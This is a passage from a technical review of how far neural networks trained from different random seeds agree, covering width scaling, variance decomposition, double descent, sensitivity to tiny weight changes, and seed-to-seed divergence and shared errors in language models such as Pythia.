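Noisy labels cause a similar problem. In the kernel limit, a network trained to completion fits every training label exactly, even the wrong ones. Networks trained from different seeds therefore learn the same errors, and their predictions at nearby inputs shift in the same way. Feature learning does not always help either. On two classes of CIFAR-10, Lauditi and colleagues found that adapted kernels had a lower test loss than fixed ones given enough examples, but overfitted and did worse for a small range of training set sizes.

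Networks can also compute the same function because they have stopped learning. Yang and Hu describe a sequence of inputs and very large gradient steps after which every ReLU unit outputs zero. The gradient is then zero too, so these networks compute the zero function permanently.

Under strong conditions, wide networks all learn the same function, and it is the correct one. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden rewrite the squared loss in terms of the distribution of units instead of the individual weights. In this form the loss is convex, so it has no poor local minima. Training could still stop at other points, but Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden show that it doesn't if the initial distribution covers all possible weights. The network then converges to the target function as width and training time grow. Their result assumes unlimited data without label noise, and a wide final layer with the output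 scaled by $1/N$.

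## How variation between runs changes as networks widen

The theory of wide networks that learn features predicts that the variance between seeds falls in proportion to $1/N$ for a fixed task and training time. Experiments support this when networks train on each example only once. When networks train on the same data many times, as image classifiers usually do, changing a single weight can cause nearly as much disagreement as choosing a new seed. The benefit of extra width then depends on the task, the labels and the length of training.

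### Splitting the variance

A trained network's prediction at an input $x$ depends on its training sample $S$, its initial weights and the order of the data. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, separate the effect of the sample from the other two with the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x))=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid S]\big)}_{\text{sampling variance}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid S)\big]}_{\text{seed variance}}.$$

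Sampling variance measures how much the average prediction over all seeds changes from one training sample to another. Seed variance measures how much predictions differ between seeds when networks are trained on the same training sample.

Suppose networks trained from two different seeds predict 2 and 4 after training on one sample, and 6 and 8 after training on another. The averages are 3 and 7, so the sampling variance is 4. Each prediction differs from its sample's average by 1, so the seed variance is 1 and the total variance is 5. Only the seed variance affects how much two independent runs on the same sample disagree, and their mean squared difference is twice that variance, or 2. For runs on independently drawn samples, the mean squared difference is twice the total variance, or 10.

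The law can also split the seed variance into a part for the initial weights and a part for the data order, but the sizes of the two parts can depend on which source comes first. Suppose the initial weights determine a number $u$ and the data order a number $v$, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If the prediction is $u+v$, varying either source alone gives a variance of 1, and varying both gives 2. If the prediction is $uv$, the variance is 1 whether one source varies or both do, so fixing the data order removes none of the variation. Networks that train for a long time often behave more like the product than the sum.

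### Networks with one hidden layer

Neal and colleagues tested Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat's 1992 claim that a network's bias falls and its variance rises as it gains hidden units. Bias here is the squared error of the average prediction. They trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, without weight decay or other regularization, and in most cases continued long after the networks fitted every training example. To separate the variance due to the random seed from the variance due to the training set, they trained 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds on each of ten resampled training sets.

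Bias and total variance both fell as the networks widened. Sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off, while seed variance fell steadily once the networks had more than enough parameters to fit the data. Total variance fell even with only 100 training digits, which many different functions can fit. In a regression task with 80 noisy points from a sine curve, the learned functions were visibly more alike at width 1,000 than at width 15, and still more alike at 10,000. Adding layers instead of units did not give the same trend.

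These networks used the default initialization of PyTorch, a common software library. With this initialization, networks approach a kernel limit as they widen. Some variance between runs remains in that limit, so the measured decline need not continue to zero.

Neal and colleagues also proved a bound on the variance from the initial weights. They assume that only a few directions in the space of weights matter to training, and that training reaches the same values in those directions from every start. In all other directions the weights keep their initial values. If each of the $P$ weights starts from a normal distribution with variance $1/P$, then

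$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x))\le C\,\frac{2L^2}{P},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the prediction can change with the weights. The bound goes to zero if $L$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt P$.

The bound depends heavily on $L$, which in a linear model is the length of the feature vector. If the length stays at 1 as the model gains features, the bound falls as $1/P$. If every new feature adds about 1 to the squared length, $L^2$ grows as fast as $P$ and the bound does not fall. The kernel limit corresponds to the second case, so the theorem is compatible with the variance that remains there. The theorem also makes the very strong assumption that every start leads to the same values in the important directions, which excludes cases like the one-unit network for $|x|$, whose learned function depends on the seed.

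### Wide networks trained on fresh data

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested the feature-learning limit on larger tasks, using the maximal update parameterization and mostly online training. They trained ResNets, whose width is the number of channels per layer, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million images in the style of CIFAR-10. They also trained transformers on Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103) and web text (C4).

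They compared the networks' losses throughout training and their outputs on individual test inputs. For a given image or hidden word, they recorded the logit of the correct answer, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability. As width increased, the networks' logits followed nearly the same path through training. Averaged over test inputs, the root mean squared distance to the logits of the widest network shrank steadily, and so did the distance between each width and the next. Networks of different widths necessarily start from different weights, so close agreement between them also implies that the initial weights have little influence.

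The width at which the loss curves became nearly indistinguishable from those of wider networks depended strongly on the task:

| Task | Amount of training | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes with heavily altered images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | one pass | 4,000 |

These widths are realistic. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a width of 12,288. But the required width also rose with training time. On ImageNet and both text collections, the curves coincided early in training, then the narrower networks fell behind, starting with the narrowest. Vyas and colleagues claim agreement only for a fixed training time. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and the extra training could offset some of the benefit of extra width.

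The variance of the outputs between initializations was inversely proportional to width, as the theory predicts. Late in training, the loss at width $N$ on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 fitted the form $D+C\,N^{-\beta}$ very well, but $\beta$ differed between the tasks and was clearly not 1, the value that a small correction to the infinite-width limit would give. By then the networks were too far from the limit for the theory's first correction to describe them.

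Agreement at realistic widths depended on the parameterization and is not a property of wide networks in general. With the standard parameterization and one learning rate for all widths, the widest transformers failed to learn, and the outputs of the others did not steadily approach a common value. With the kernel parameterization, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 needed much larger widths before its behavior settled.

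All the networks in these comparisons received their data in the same order. The experiments show that training can erase the effect of a wide network's initial weights, but they don't test whether two networks trained on the examples in different orders would agree.

### Why pooling narrow networks does not replace width

Finite-width theory predicts that averaging many narrow networks does not reproduce a wide one. Vyas and colleagues tested this by averaging the logits of networks with different initial weights. Averaging lowered the loss of narrow networks, but a single wide network still did better. The remaining gap, which they call the bias of narrower width, was much larger than the reduction from averaging, and it was larger on harder tasks. In their ImageNet tests, averaging more than three networks brought little further gain, so adding more networks would probably not have closed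 the gap.

Part of the explanation is that narrow networks learn more slowly. Vyas and colleagues analyzed this in the kernel regime, where the target is a sum of components that the network learns independently. If component $k$ makes up a share $c_k$ of the target and the network learns it at rate $\lambda_k$, the loss after time $t$ is

$$\sum_k c_k\,e^{-2\lambda_k t}.$$

The rates hardly changed with width, but in narrow networks the components were slightly different functions, so more of the target fell into slow ones. Suppose there are two components with rates 1 and 0.1, and the slow one makes up 10% of the target for a wide network and 20% for a narrow one. At $t=5$ the fast component contributes almost nothing to the loss, which is 0.037 for the wide network and 0.074 for the narrow one. Every narrow network has the same deficit, so they learn similar functions and averaging them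 does not help.

### Training repeatedly on the same data

Vyas and colleagues also trained networks for many passes over 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. On test images, both bias and variance went toward zero as the networks widened. On the training images, the losses of single networks kept differing across widths, and both bias and variance remained even at the largest widths they could try.

The training error is nearly zero, so these remaining differences are small in absolute terms, and Vyas and colleagues had to compare the losses on a logarithmic scale. The differences don't mean that the networks labeled many training images differently, but they do show that not every aspect of a network's behavior converges at practical widths. The infinite-width theorems don't rule out such differences, because the theorems hold training time fixed as width grows.

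When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were noisy, the variance was much larger than with clean labels, and the test performance of single networks differed considerably between widths. Some pools of narrower networks beat pools of wider ones. Vyas and colleagues suspect that this reversal can happen only when training repeats data. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which pools of language models trained repeatedly on a small corpus beat larger single models.

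### The size at which a network can just fit its data

Agreement can also fall and then rise again as networks grow. Test error can peak around the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a network can fit its whole training set, and then fall again at larger sizes. This pattern is called double descent.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the functions that different networks learn. They chose three images and considered the plane of all their weighted combinations, which contains the images and blends of them. They then colored each point by the label a network gave it to map the network's decision regions. Their reproducibility score is the share of points to which two networks assign the same label, averaged over 500 such planes with 2,500 points each.

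In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, two runs of ResNet-18 agreed on 83.7% of these points. Two runs of a small vision transformer agreed on 75.1%, and two runs of MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, agreed on 66.5%. Among the convolutional networks, wider ones had higher agreement, and the widest had the highest of all the models tested. These figures include many points between real images, so they aren't comparable with disagreement on a normal test set.

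To find the threshold, Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 through a parameter $k$, which is 64 in the standard network. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained each network for 4,000 passes through the training set.

| Width parameter $k$ | Test error | Decision regions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | at a local minimum | network too small to fit many of the images |
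| 10 | at its peak | many small fragments, different in each run |
| 20 | falling | less fragmented, with smoother boundaries |
| 64 | lower still | smooth and similar between runs |

Very narrow networks agreed with each other because they could not fit the wrong labels at all. At $k=10$, networks could fit most of the wrong labels, but only by dividing the space of images into small regions that differed from seed to seed. Wider networks could fit the same labels with less effect on their other predictions.

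This is clear evidence against a steady rise in agreement with size, but only under particular conditions. With clean labels, the decision regions hardly changed once $k$ reached 4. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is not expected when training stops early, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Training for those models usually passes over the data only once or a few times, so they may never reach the point where they can only just fit their training set.

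### How tiny changes produce nearly the full variation

Giving two runs the same initial weights may barely reduce how much they differ, even though the initial weights are the most obvious reason for the difference. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, varying one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. Two runs chose different labels for 10.7% of test images when only the initial weights varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.5% when only the graphics processor's rounding errors varied. When every source varied at once, the figure was 10.7%.

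They then changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent, and kept everything else fixed. In one example the change was about $5\times10^{-10}$. After three passes through the data, the accuracies of the original and altered networks differed by more than ten percentage points. By the end of training both were about 90% accurate, but such pairs disagreed on 10.6% of test images. The table compares this with fully independent runs on other tasks.

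| Network and data | Disagreement on labels, independent runs | Disagreement on labels, one weight changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small recurrent language model, Penn Treebank | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.56% | 0.30% |

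On CIFAR-10, predictions differed less between runs for larger ResNets, but these networks were no less sensitive to changing a single weight. The same change altered none of the test predictions of linear classifiers, whose loss is convex. Networks with just one hidden layer were already sensitive to it.

In training of this kind, small differences grow until the runs have settled on different solutions, so the final disagreement hardly depends on the size of the initial difference. Extra width may therefore help less in long training. For example, a difference of $5\times10^{-10}$ that doubles every ten steps reaches 1 after about 310 steps. If a hundredfold increase in width makes the initial difference ten times smaller, it reaches 1 only 33 steps later. Real differences need not grow at a constant rate, and the rate may itself depend on width, but the calculation shows how runs that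 agree after short training can still disagree after long training.

In other experiments, the initial weights mattered more than the data order. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured churn, the share of test images that two runs label differently.

| Fixed between runs | Churn on CPU |
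|---|---|
| nothing | 7.96% |
| data order and image alterations | 7.87% |
| initial weights | 5.74% |
| all of these | 0% |

With everything fixed, churn on a graphics processor was still 3.7% because rounding errors differed between runs. The drop from 7.96% to 5.74% conflicts with Summers and Dinneen's finding that the initial weights had no special role.

The length of training may account for part of the conflict. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiments of Summers and Dinneen with a small ResNet. After four passes through CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights gave 26% less variance in test accuracy than varying every source of randomness. After 64 passes there was no significant difference. After 128 passes, runs that differed only in having one initial weight multiplied by 1.001 disagreed on 5.14% of test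 images, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different seeds. The relative importance of the sources still seems to depend on the setting, since the initial weights also mattered more in Apicella and colleagues' tabular experiments.

### Equal accuracy and different mistakes

Runs that differ in many predictions can still be equally good. Jordan trained the small ResNet 60,000 times, with 64 passes over the training data in each run. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. To test whether this gap reflected a difference in quality, Jordan split the test set into halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so nearly all their apparent advantage was luck with particular images.

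A simple model explains this. Suppose each test image has its own probability that a run misclassifies it, and that in any one run the errors on different images are independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins. The standard deviation of test accuracy would then be 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Variances subtract, so the part that the model does not explain has a standard deviation of about

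$$\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx0.034$$

percentage points. Jordan's more exact estimate for accuracy on the whole distribution of images is 0.033. For 1,000 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet it is 0.034.

Individual predictions still vary between runs. In one of Jordan's examples, 36.2% of runs classified an image correctly, so there is a 46% chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen runs gets it right. These differences cancel over thousands of images, so the runs have almost equal accuracy. The argument removes a reason to search for a lucky seed, but it does not mean that networks disagree any less.

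The average disagreement between runs nevertheless equals their average error under a condition called class-wise calibration. The condition holds if, among the images that a share $q$ of runs assign to a class, a share $q$ belong to that class. Suppose that for each image in a group, 30% of runs say cat and 70% say dog. Two runs disagree on such an image with probability $2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$. By calibration, 30% of the images are cats, which 70% of runs get wrong, and 70% are dogs, which 30% of runs get wrong, so the average error is also 0.42. Jiang and colleagues established this equality in 2021, and Jordan gives a short general proof.

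If calibration held at every size, larger networks would agree more only to the extent that they made fewer errors, and the ratio of disagreement to error would stay at 1. Measurements by Bhojanapalli and colleagues can be used to check this ratio for two common networks. One is a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and the other is a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

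| Data | Error | Churn | Churn where one network is right | Churn where it is wrong | Churn divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 0.63 |

On the CIFAR sets, disagreement was almost equal to error, as calibration implies. On ImageNet it was much lower, because the runs shared many errors. When one network was wrong about an ImageNet photograph, another gave the same wrong label 55% of the time. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have similar error rates but very different churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared the full predicted probabilities and found that they differed significantly between runs, so churn is not only a matter of near ties between two labels.

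Networks trained with different seeds also differ more in underlying accuracy on images unlike the training data. Jordan tested the ImageNet networks on ObjectNet, artistic renditions and sketches. The standard deviation of their underlying accuracy was between 0.18 and 0.26 percentage points, at least five times as large as on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

A larger model can also vary more between runs. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognize paraphrases, running each size 1,000 times from the same pretrained weights on 3,668 examples. The standard deviation of the underlying accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Earlier work that Jordan cites suggests that raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate can reduce this instability, so the training settings are probably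 a bigger cause than size itself.

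## How far language models trained from different seeds agree

In the experiments with wide networks, outputs converged with a single pass through the data but stayed different with long training on the same examples. Language models usually see each piece of text only once or a few times, so runs from different seeds should agree fairly well. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) puts the differences on a common scale by estimating KL divergence from the probabilities that models give to 10,000 texts. Several of its comparisons use Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same collection of text.

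| Models compared | Typical KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Two seeds of Pythia with 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| Two sizes of Pythia | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Two models of the same type, such as two Llama 2 variants | 0.95 |
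| Two models of any type | 2.2 |

Changing the seed altered Pythia's predictions less than changing the model's size did, and far less than switching to an unrelated model. The rows use different sets of models, so only the large gaps between them are informative. For comparison, the entropy of the texts is about 0.71 bits per byte.

Within a single run, the outputs also settle long before the weights do. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance Pythia's weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The KL divergence between its earlier and later outputs grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps changed the outputs 1.6 times as much.

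### Agreement during training

Pythia includes ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the predictions of five runs of each size on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, at points from the start of training to step 128,000, and found that agreement did not rise steadily.

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models output or learn |
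|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | overall token frequencies, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | first use of context |
| after 2,000 | rises slowly in the larger models | better use of text far back in the context |

The loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions were diverging. For example, a text might contain two regularities. Before learning either, two models predict only token frequencies and therefore agree. If one model then learns the first regularity and the other learns the second, both losses fall and the predictions diverge. The models agree again only when each has learned both regularities.

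After diverging, larger models converged again faster than smaller ones. The smallest models hardly converged again at all, and they ended training about as far apart as they were before it. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that the smallest models do not converge to a shared solution. However, untrained models are a demanding baseline, because they all give every token nearly the same probability and so agree closely without having learned anything.

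The last phase began at about the time the models started to benefit from long contexts. Researchers link this ability to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The timing suggests that induction heads help stabilize training, but does not prove that they do. The early phases overlap with the learning rate's rise from zero, which may affect when they start and end.

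One of the five seeds may have distorted the result for the largest model size. Kishino and colleagues left out seed 3 of the 410-million-parameter model because its loss spiked during training, while Fehlauer and colleagues included it. An abnormal run would normally increase the measured disagreement, so it can't explain why the larger models agreed more.

The pattern also appeared on a grammar test, in which a model must give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair. Runs of BERT, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, also diverged and then slowly converged. BERT's earliest phases can't be checked because its developers saved no versions between the start and step 20,000.

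### The words on which seeds agree

Average divergence combines very different results for different words. The Pythia runs stayed close together on frequent tokens after step 256. On infrequent tokens, they moved far apart and finished further from each other than they had started. Agreement was also higher on function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, than on nouns, adjectives and verbs. Because function words are mostly frequent, Fehlauer and colleagues ran a regression that included frequency, word class and model size together, which supported the same conclusions.

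Verbs generally converged more than nouns. Among verbs, base forms and past tenses converged more than participles. The 410-million-parameter runs were no closer together on nouns at the end of training than at the start, and they were further apart on some noun classes.

The average KL divergence between models trained from different seeds varied with the next token. It was 0.013 where the next token was "ptions", the end of a longer word, 0.41 where it was "whether", and 2.87 where it was "LEY", a fragment in capital letters. The start of a word often leaves only one plausible ending, which any competent model will predict.

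Models trained from different seeds agreed strongly on tokens that the finished models predicted with near certainty. They disagreed more on less predictable tokens, but about as much on those with a loss of 1 bit as on those with a loss of over 8 bits. A high loss doesn't have to come with disagreement, because when the context leaves the next token uncertain, all the models can assign similar probabilities to the possible tokens.

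### How disagreement falls with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues followed the trend in larger models from several families. They used web text from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training. They measured disagreement by the spread, which is the reduction in loss from pooling the models' predictions (here by averaging log probabilities). Because a small pool captures only part of the variation in a large group, they multiplied the spread of $S$ models by $S/(S-1)$, which doubles the figure for a pair.

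In every family, the spread fell roughly as $P^{-\gamma}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters. The error that the members share, which is the excess loss left after pooling, fell faster.

| Family | Parameters | Exponent of the spread | Exponent of the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 410 million | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on the web text C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 |
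| DataDecide, trained on the mixed corpus Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion to 14 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Character-level models | 0.9 million to 170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 |

The Qwen pairs differ in training data and method as well as in seed. All the other groups differ only in seed.

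For DataDecide on C4, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the spread to $10^{-0.162}$, or 69%, of its original value and the shared error to $10^{-0.240}$, or 58%. Halving the spread takes $2^{1/0.162}$, or about 72, times as many parameters, while halving the shared error takes about 18 times as many. The measured spread fits the exponent of 0.162 well. It fell by 38%, from 0.034 to 0.021 nats per byte, as parameters increased 17-fold, from 76 million to 1.28 billion.

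The Pythia exponent is less certain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues get 0.138 from a fit to all five model sizes and 0.200 from the fit that separates spread from shared error. The second fit uses only the three largest sizes. Before fitting, they dropped runs whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for their size. This removed eight of the fifty Pythia runs, four of them at the smallest size. Including all eight raises the five-size exponent from 0.138 to 0.169.

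The two ways of measuring disagreement give similar results. The spread of Pythia with 410 million parameters is 0.030 nats per byte. When predictions differ only slightly, the KL divergence between two members is about twice the corrected spread, or 0.086 bits per byte here. Kishino and colleagues found about 0.1 bits per byte on other text. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance between two seeds is therefore at most about 0.17 per byte. The low-loss bound for models this far from the irreducible loss is 0.74, so seeds agree much better than their losses alone guarantee.

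Language models trained from different seeds share most of their error. If the irreducible loss is 0.334 nats per byte, the lowest loss that any tested model reached, between 86% and 92% of the excess loss of the Pythia and Delphi models is shared. A lower irreducible loss would make the shared part larger. In Delphi, the shared part fell from 91% at the smallest size to 86% at the largest. It would instead grow with size if the irreducible loss were below 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family, but the fits are consistent only with values above 0.26.

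More training data did little to make models trained from different seeds agree. The larger Delphi and DataDecide models trained on more text than the smaller ones, so their exponents combine the effects of size and data. The character-level models test the effect of data more cleanly, and their spread changed little as training text grew from 25 to 400 bytes per parameter. For three Qwen pairs, the spread fell as the context grew to about 16 tokens, then changed only slightly up to 32,768 tokens.

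One likely reason for the slow decline is that models trained from different seeds converge slowly on difficult tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by the uncertainty of a separate model's predictions (OLMo-7B) and used the same groups for every Pythia size. The spread fell fastest on the easiest tokens, so difficult tokens made up a growing share of the remaining spread.

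A mixture of this kind can make the overall decline slow as models grow. Suppose half the spread comes from easy tokens and falls with an exponent of 0.4, and the other half comes from hard tokens and falls with an exponent of 0.1. The first tenfold increase in size removes 40% of the spread. The third removes only 29% of the remaining spread, because by then most of it comes from hard tokens. No one yet knows why each group should follow a power law.

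### Whether disagreement can keep falling more slowly than loss

If the measured exponents hold indefinitely, they are hard to reconcile with the midpoint bound. Under that bound, the spread between a pair of models can exceed the gain from doubling their size only if training leaves them short of the best loss for their size. This suggests that if larger models are trained to their optimum, the spread cannot keep shrinking more slowly than the gain from doubling. That is an inference from the bound, and nobody has shown it directly for language models.

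The inference puts a limit on how much of the excess loss can come from disagreement. Let $f$ be the share of the excess loss that a very large pool would remove. A pair removes about half of that, $f/2$. If the excess loss falls as $P^{-\eta}$, doubling the size removes a share of $1-2^{-\eta}$, so for optimally trained models

$$f\le 2\,(1-2^{-\eta}).$$

For Pythia, where $\eta$ is 0.191, the limit is 25%. Under the separate power laws for spread and shared error, $f$ would instead approach 100% as models grow, so at least one of those laws would have to change for the 25% limit to hold.

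The limit is weaker for standard transformers. A transformer of twice the width can hold two of them side by side, but it has about four times as many parameters as each one, because every unit in each layer connects to every unit in the next. Replacing the 2 inside the brackets with 4 raises the limit for Pythia to 47%.

Current models are well below either limit. Pythia's spread is 8% to 12% of its excess loss. Each Pythia size is 2.2 to 2.5 times as large as the one before, and moving up one size lowered the loss by three to five times the spread of a pair. The models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the gain is not due to extra data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a Pythia pair would overtake a single model of twice the size only at 2.9 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member, a scale at which no one can yet test the inference.

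In one comparison, a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.5594 nats per byte, lower than the 0.5650 of a single model with 759 million parameters trained on the same amount of text. If a network with 759 million parameters can compute the pooled prediction, the larger model's loss was at least 0.0056 nats per byte above the lowest loss possible at its size. This is plausible because the larger model was earlier in its training schedule, at step 25,000 compared with step 45,000 for the pair. A model with 598 million parameters, trained on more text with nearly the same total compute as the pair, matched the pair's loss to within 0.0001.

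This result is compatible with the inference because the model that lost had not finished training. It also shows why the slow decline could continue in practice. If developers enlarge models without enough data or training to reach the best loss for the new size, the midpoint bound no longer guarantees that the spread shrinks at the same rate as the gain from doubling.

### How early the runs separate

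Vyas and colleagues gave all their networks the data in the same order, so they did not measure how much a different order would add to the spread. In the character-level models, changing the order as well as the initial weights increased the spread by only about 4% on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also started pairs of runs from the same weights, trained them identically for the first 0.5% of training, and then gave them the remaining text in different orders. Across six sizes, these pairs had between 90% and 104% of the spread of fully independent runs. As in the image classifiers, either different initial weights or different data orders can produce nearly all of the disagreement, and combining them adds little.

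Runs that separate later disagree less. If $b/T$ is the part of training that two runs share, the fraction of the independent spread that they lose is approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

| Part of training shared | Spread lost | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 89% |
| 10% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 63% | 37% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |

The first tenth of training therefore determines almost a third of what would otherwise vary between seeds. The last row is an extrapolation, because the measured runs shared at most 62.5% of training. The formula also fails at 100%, where the two runs are identical and have no spread, because it gives a reduction of only 86%.

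When two runs shared 62.5% of their training, their disagreement was 38% of that between independent runs for models with 170 million parameters, and 25% for models with 2.7 million. Disagreement therefore fell much more slowly with size for these pairs than for independent runs, with an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.13. There was only one such pair at each size, so this difference needs replication.

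Fine-tuned copies of one model are an even poorer guide to how much seeds vary. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, produced pairs with only 9% to 18% of the spread between independently trained models when applied to a partly trained model. Rewarding a late branch for disagreeing with its partner multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7. But the average loss rose by almost as much as the spread, so the pooled prediction hardly improved.

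### Errors shared by models from different developers

Language models that differ only in their seed share an architecture and a corpus, so shared errors are unsurprising. Models from different companies also share errors, and the overlap is larger for stronger models. This larger overlap seems to conflict with the finding that the shared part of the excess loss shrinks as models grow.

Kim and colleagues also analyzed 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Having the same developer or the same base architecture each raised this rate by about seven percentage points. Higher accuracy also raised it after accounting for these factors. On the first set of questions, where models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, the regression gives a rate of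 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Such close agreement suggests a common origin, and less obvious links between other models could raise the average agreement.

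To correct for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models agree if each draws its answer from its own predicted probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each give the right answer an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or 0.653. If they agree with probability 0.75, $\kappa$ is 0.28.

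Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. On both of their benchmarks, $\kappa$ rose with accuracy. This was more pronounced in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, so later training may account for part of the trend.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much of this agreement counts as excess depends on the baseline. Suppose every model answers the easy half of the questions correctly and has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the others. Each model is then 75% accurate, and under the simplest baseline, two of them would be both right or both wrong on 62.5% of questions. They actually do so on 75%, although all they have in common is which questions are hard for them. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly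 higher on harder questions, but the choice of questions and models can still change the conclusion.

Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 language models with between 1 billion and 141 billion parameters. They tested two opposing claims. One is that different models will make decisions as uniform as if a single model made them all, and the other is that equally accurate models will show what the paper calls "excessive variation in outcomes". The result fell between the two, as the models were similar but changing the prompt produced some variety.

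The results for seeds and for developers can both be correct, because they measure different things. The share of wrong answers that two models have in common can rise while the number of shared errors falls. Suppose two weak models both get 40 four-option questions wrong. On 10 of these, both choose the same tempting wrong option. On the other 30, they guess among the three wrong options and coincide 10 times. They therefore give the same wrong answer on 20 of the 40, or 50%. Two stronger models both get 9 questions wrong, 6 because of a tempting option and 3 by guessing, with one coincidence. They give the same wrong answer on 7 of the 9, or 78%, and differ on only 2 of these questions instead of 20. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also attributes many of the shared mistakes it found to tempting wrong options.

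The two kinds of study also count ignorance differently. Suppose two models know nothing about a question with four options. One gives option A a probability of 26%, the other gives option B 26%, and each divides the rest evenly among the other options. Their predictions are almost the same, so their spread is near zero and nearly all their excess loss is shared. But their top choices differ, so a multiple-choice test counts them as disagreeing. As models learn more, this kind of shared error shrinks, and a growing share of their remaining multiple-choice errors comes from shared misconceptions.

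The studies across developers also provide little evidence about the effect of size alone. Stronger models from different companies may train on much of the same text, or on text that other models generated. Either would increase their shared errors even if larger networks had no tendency to reach the same function.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

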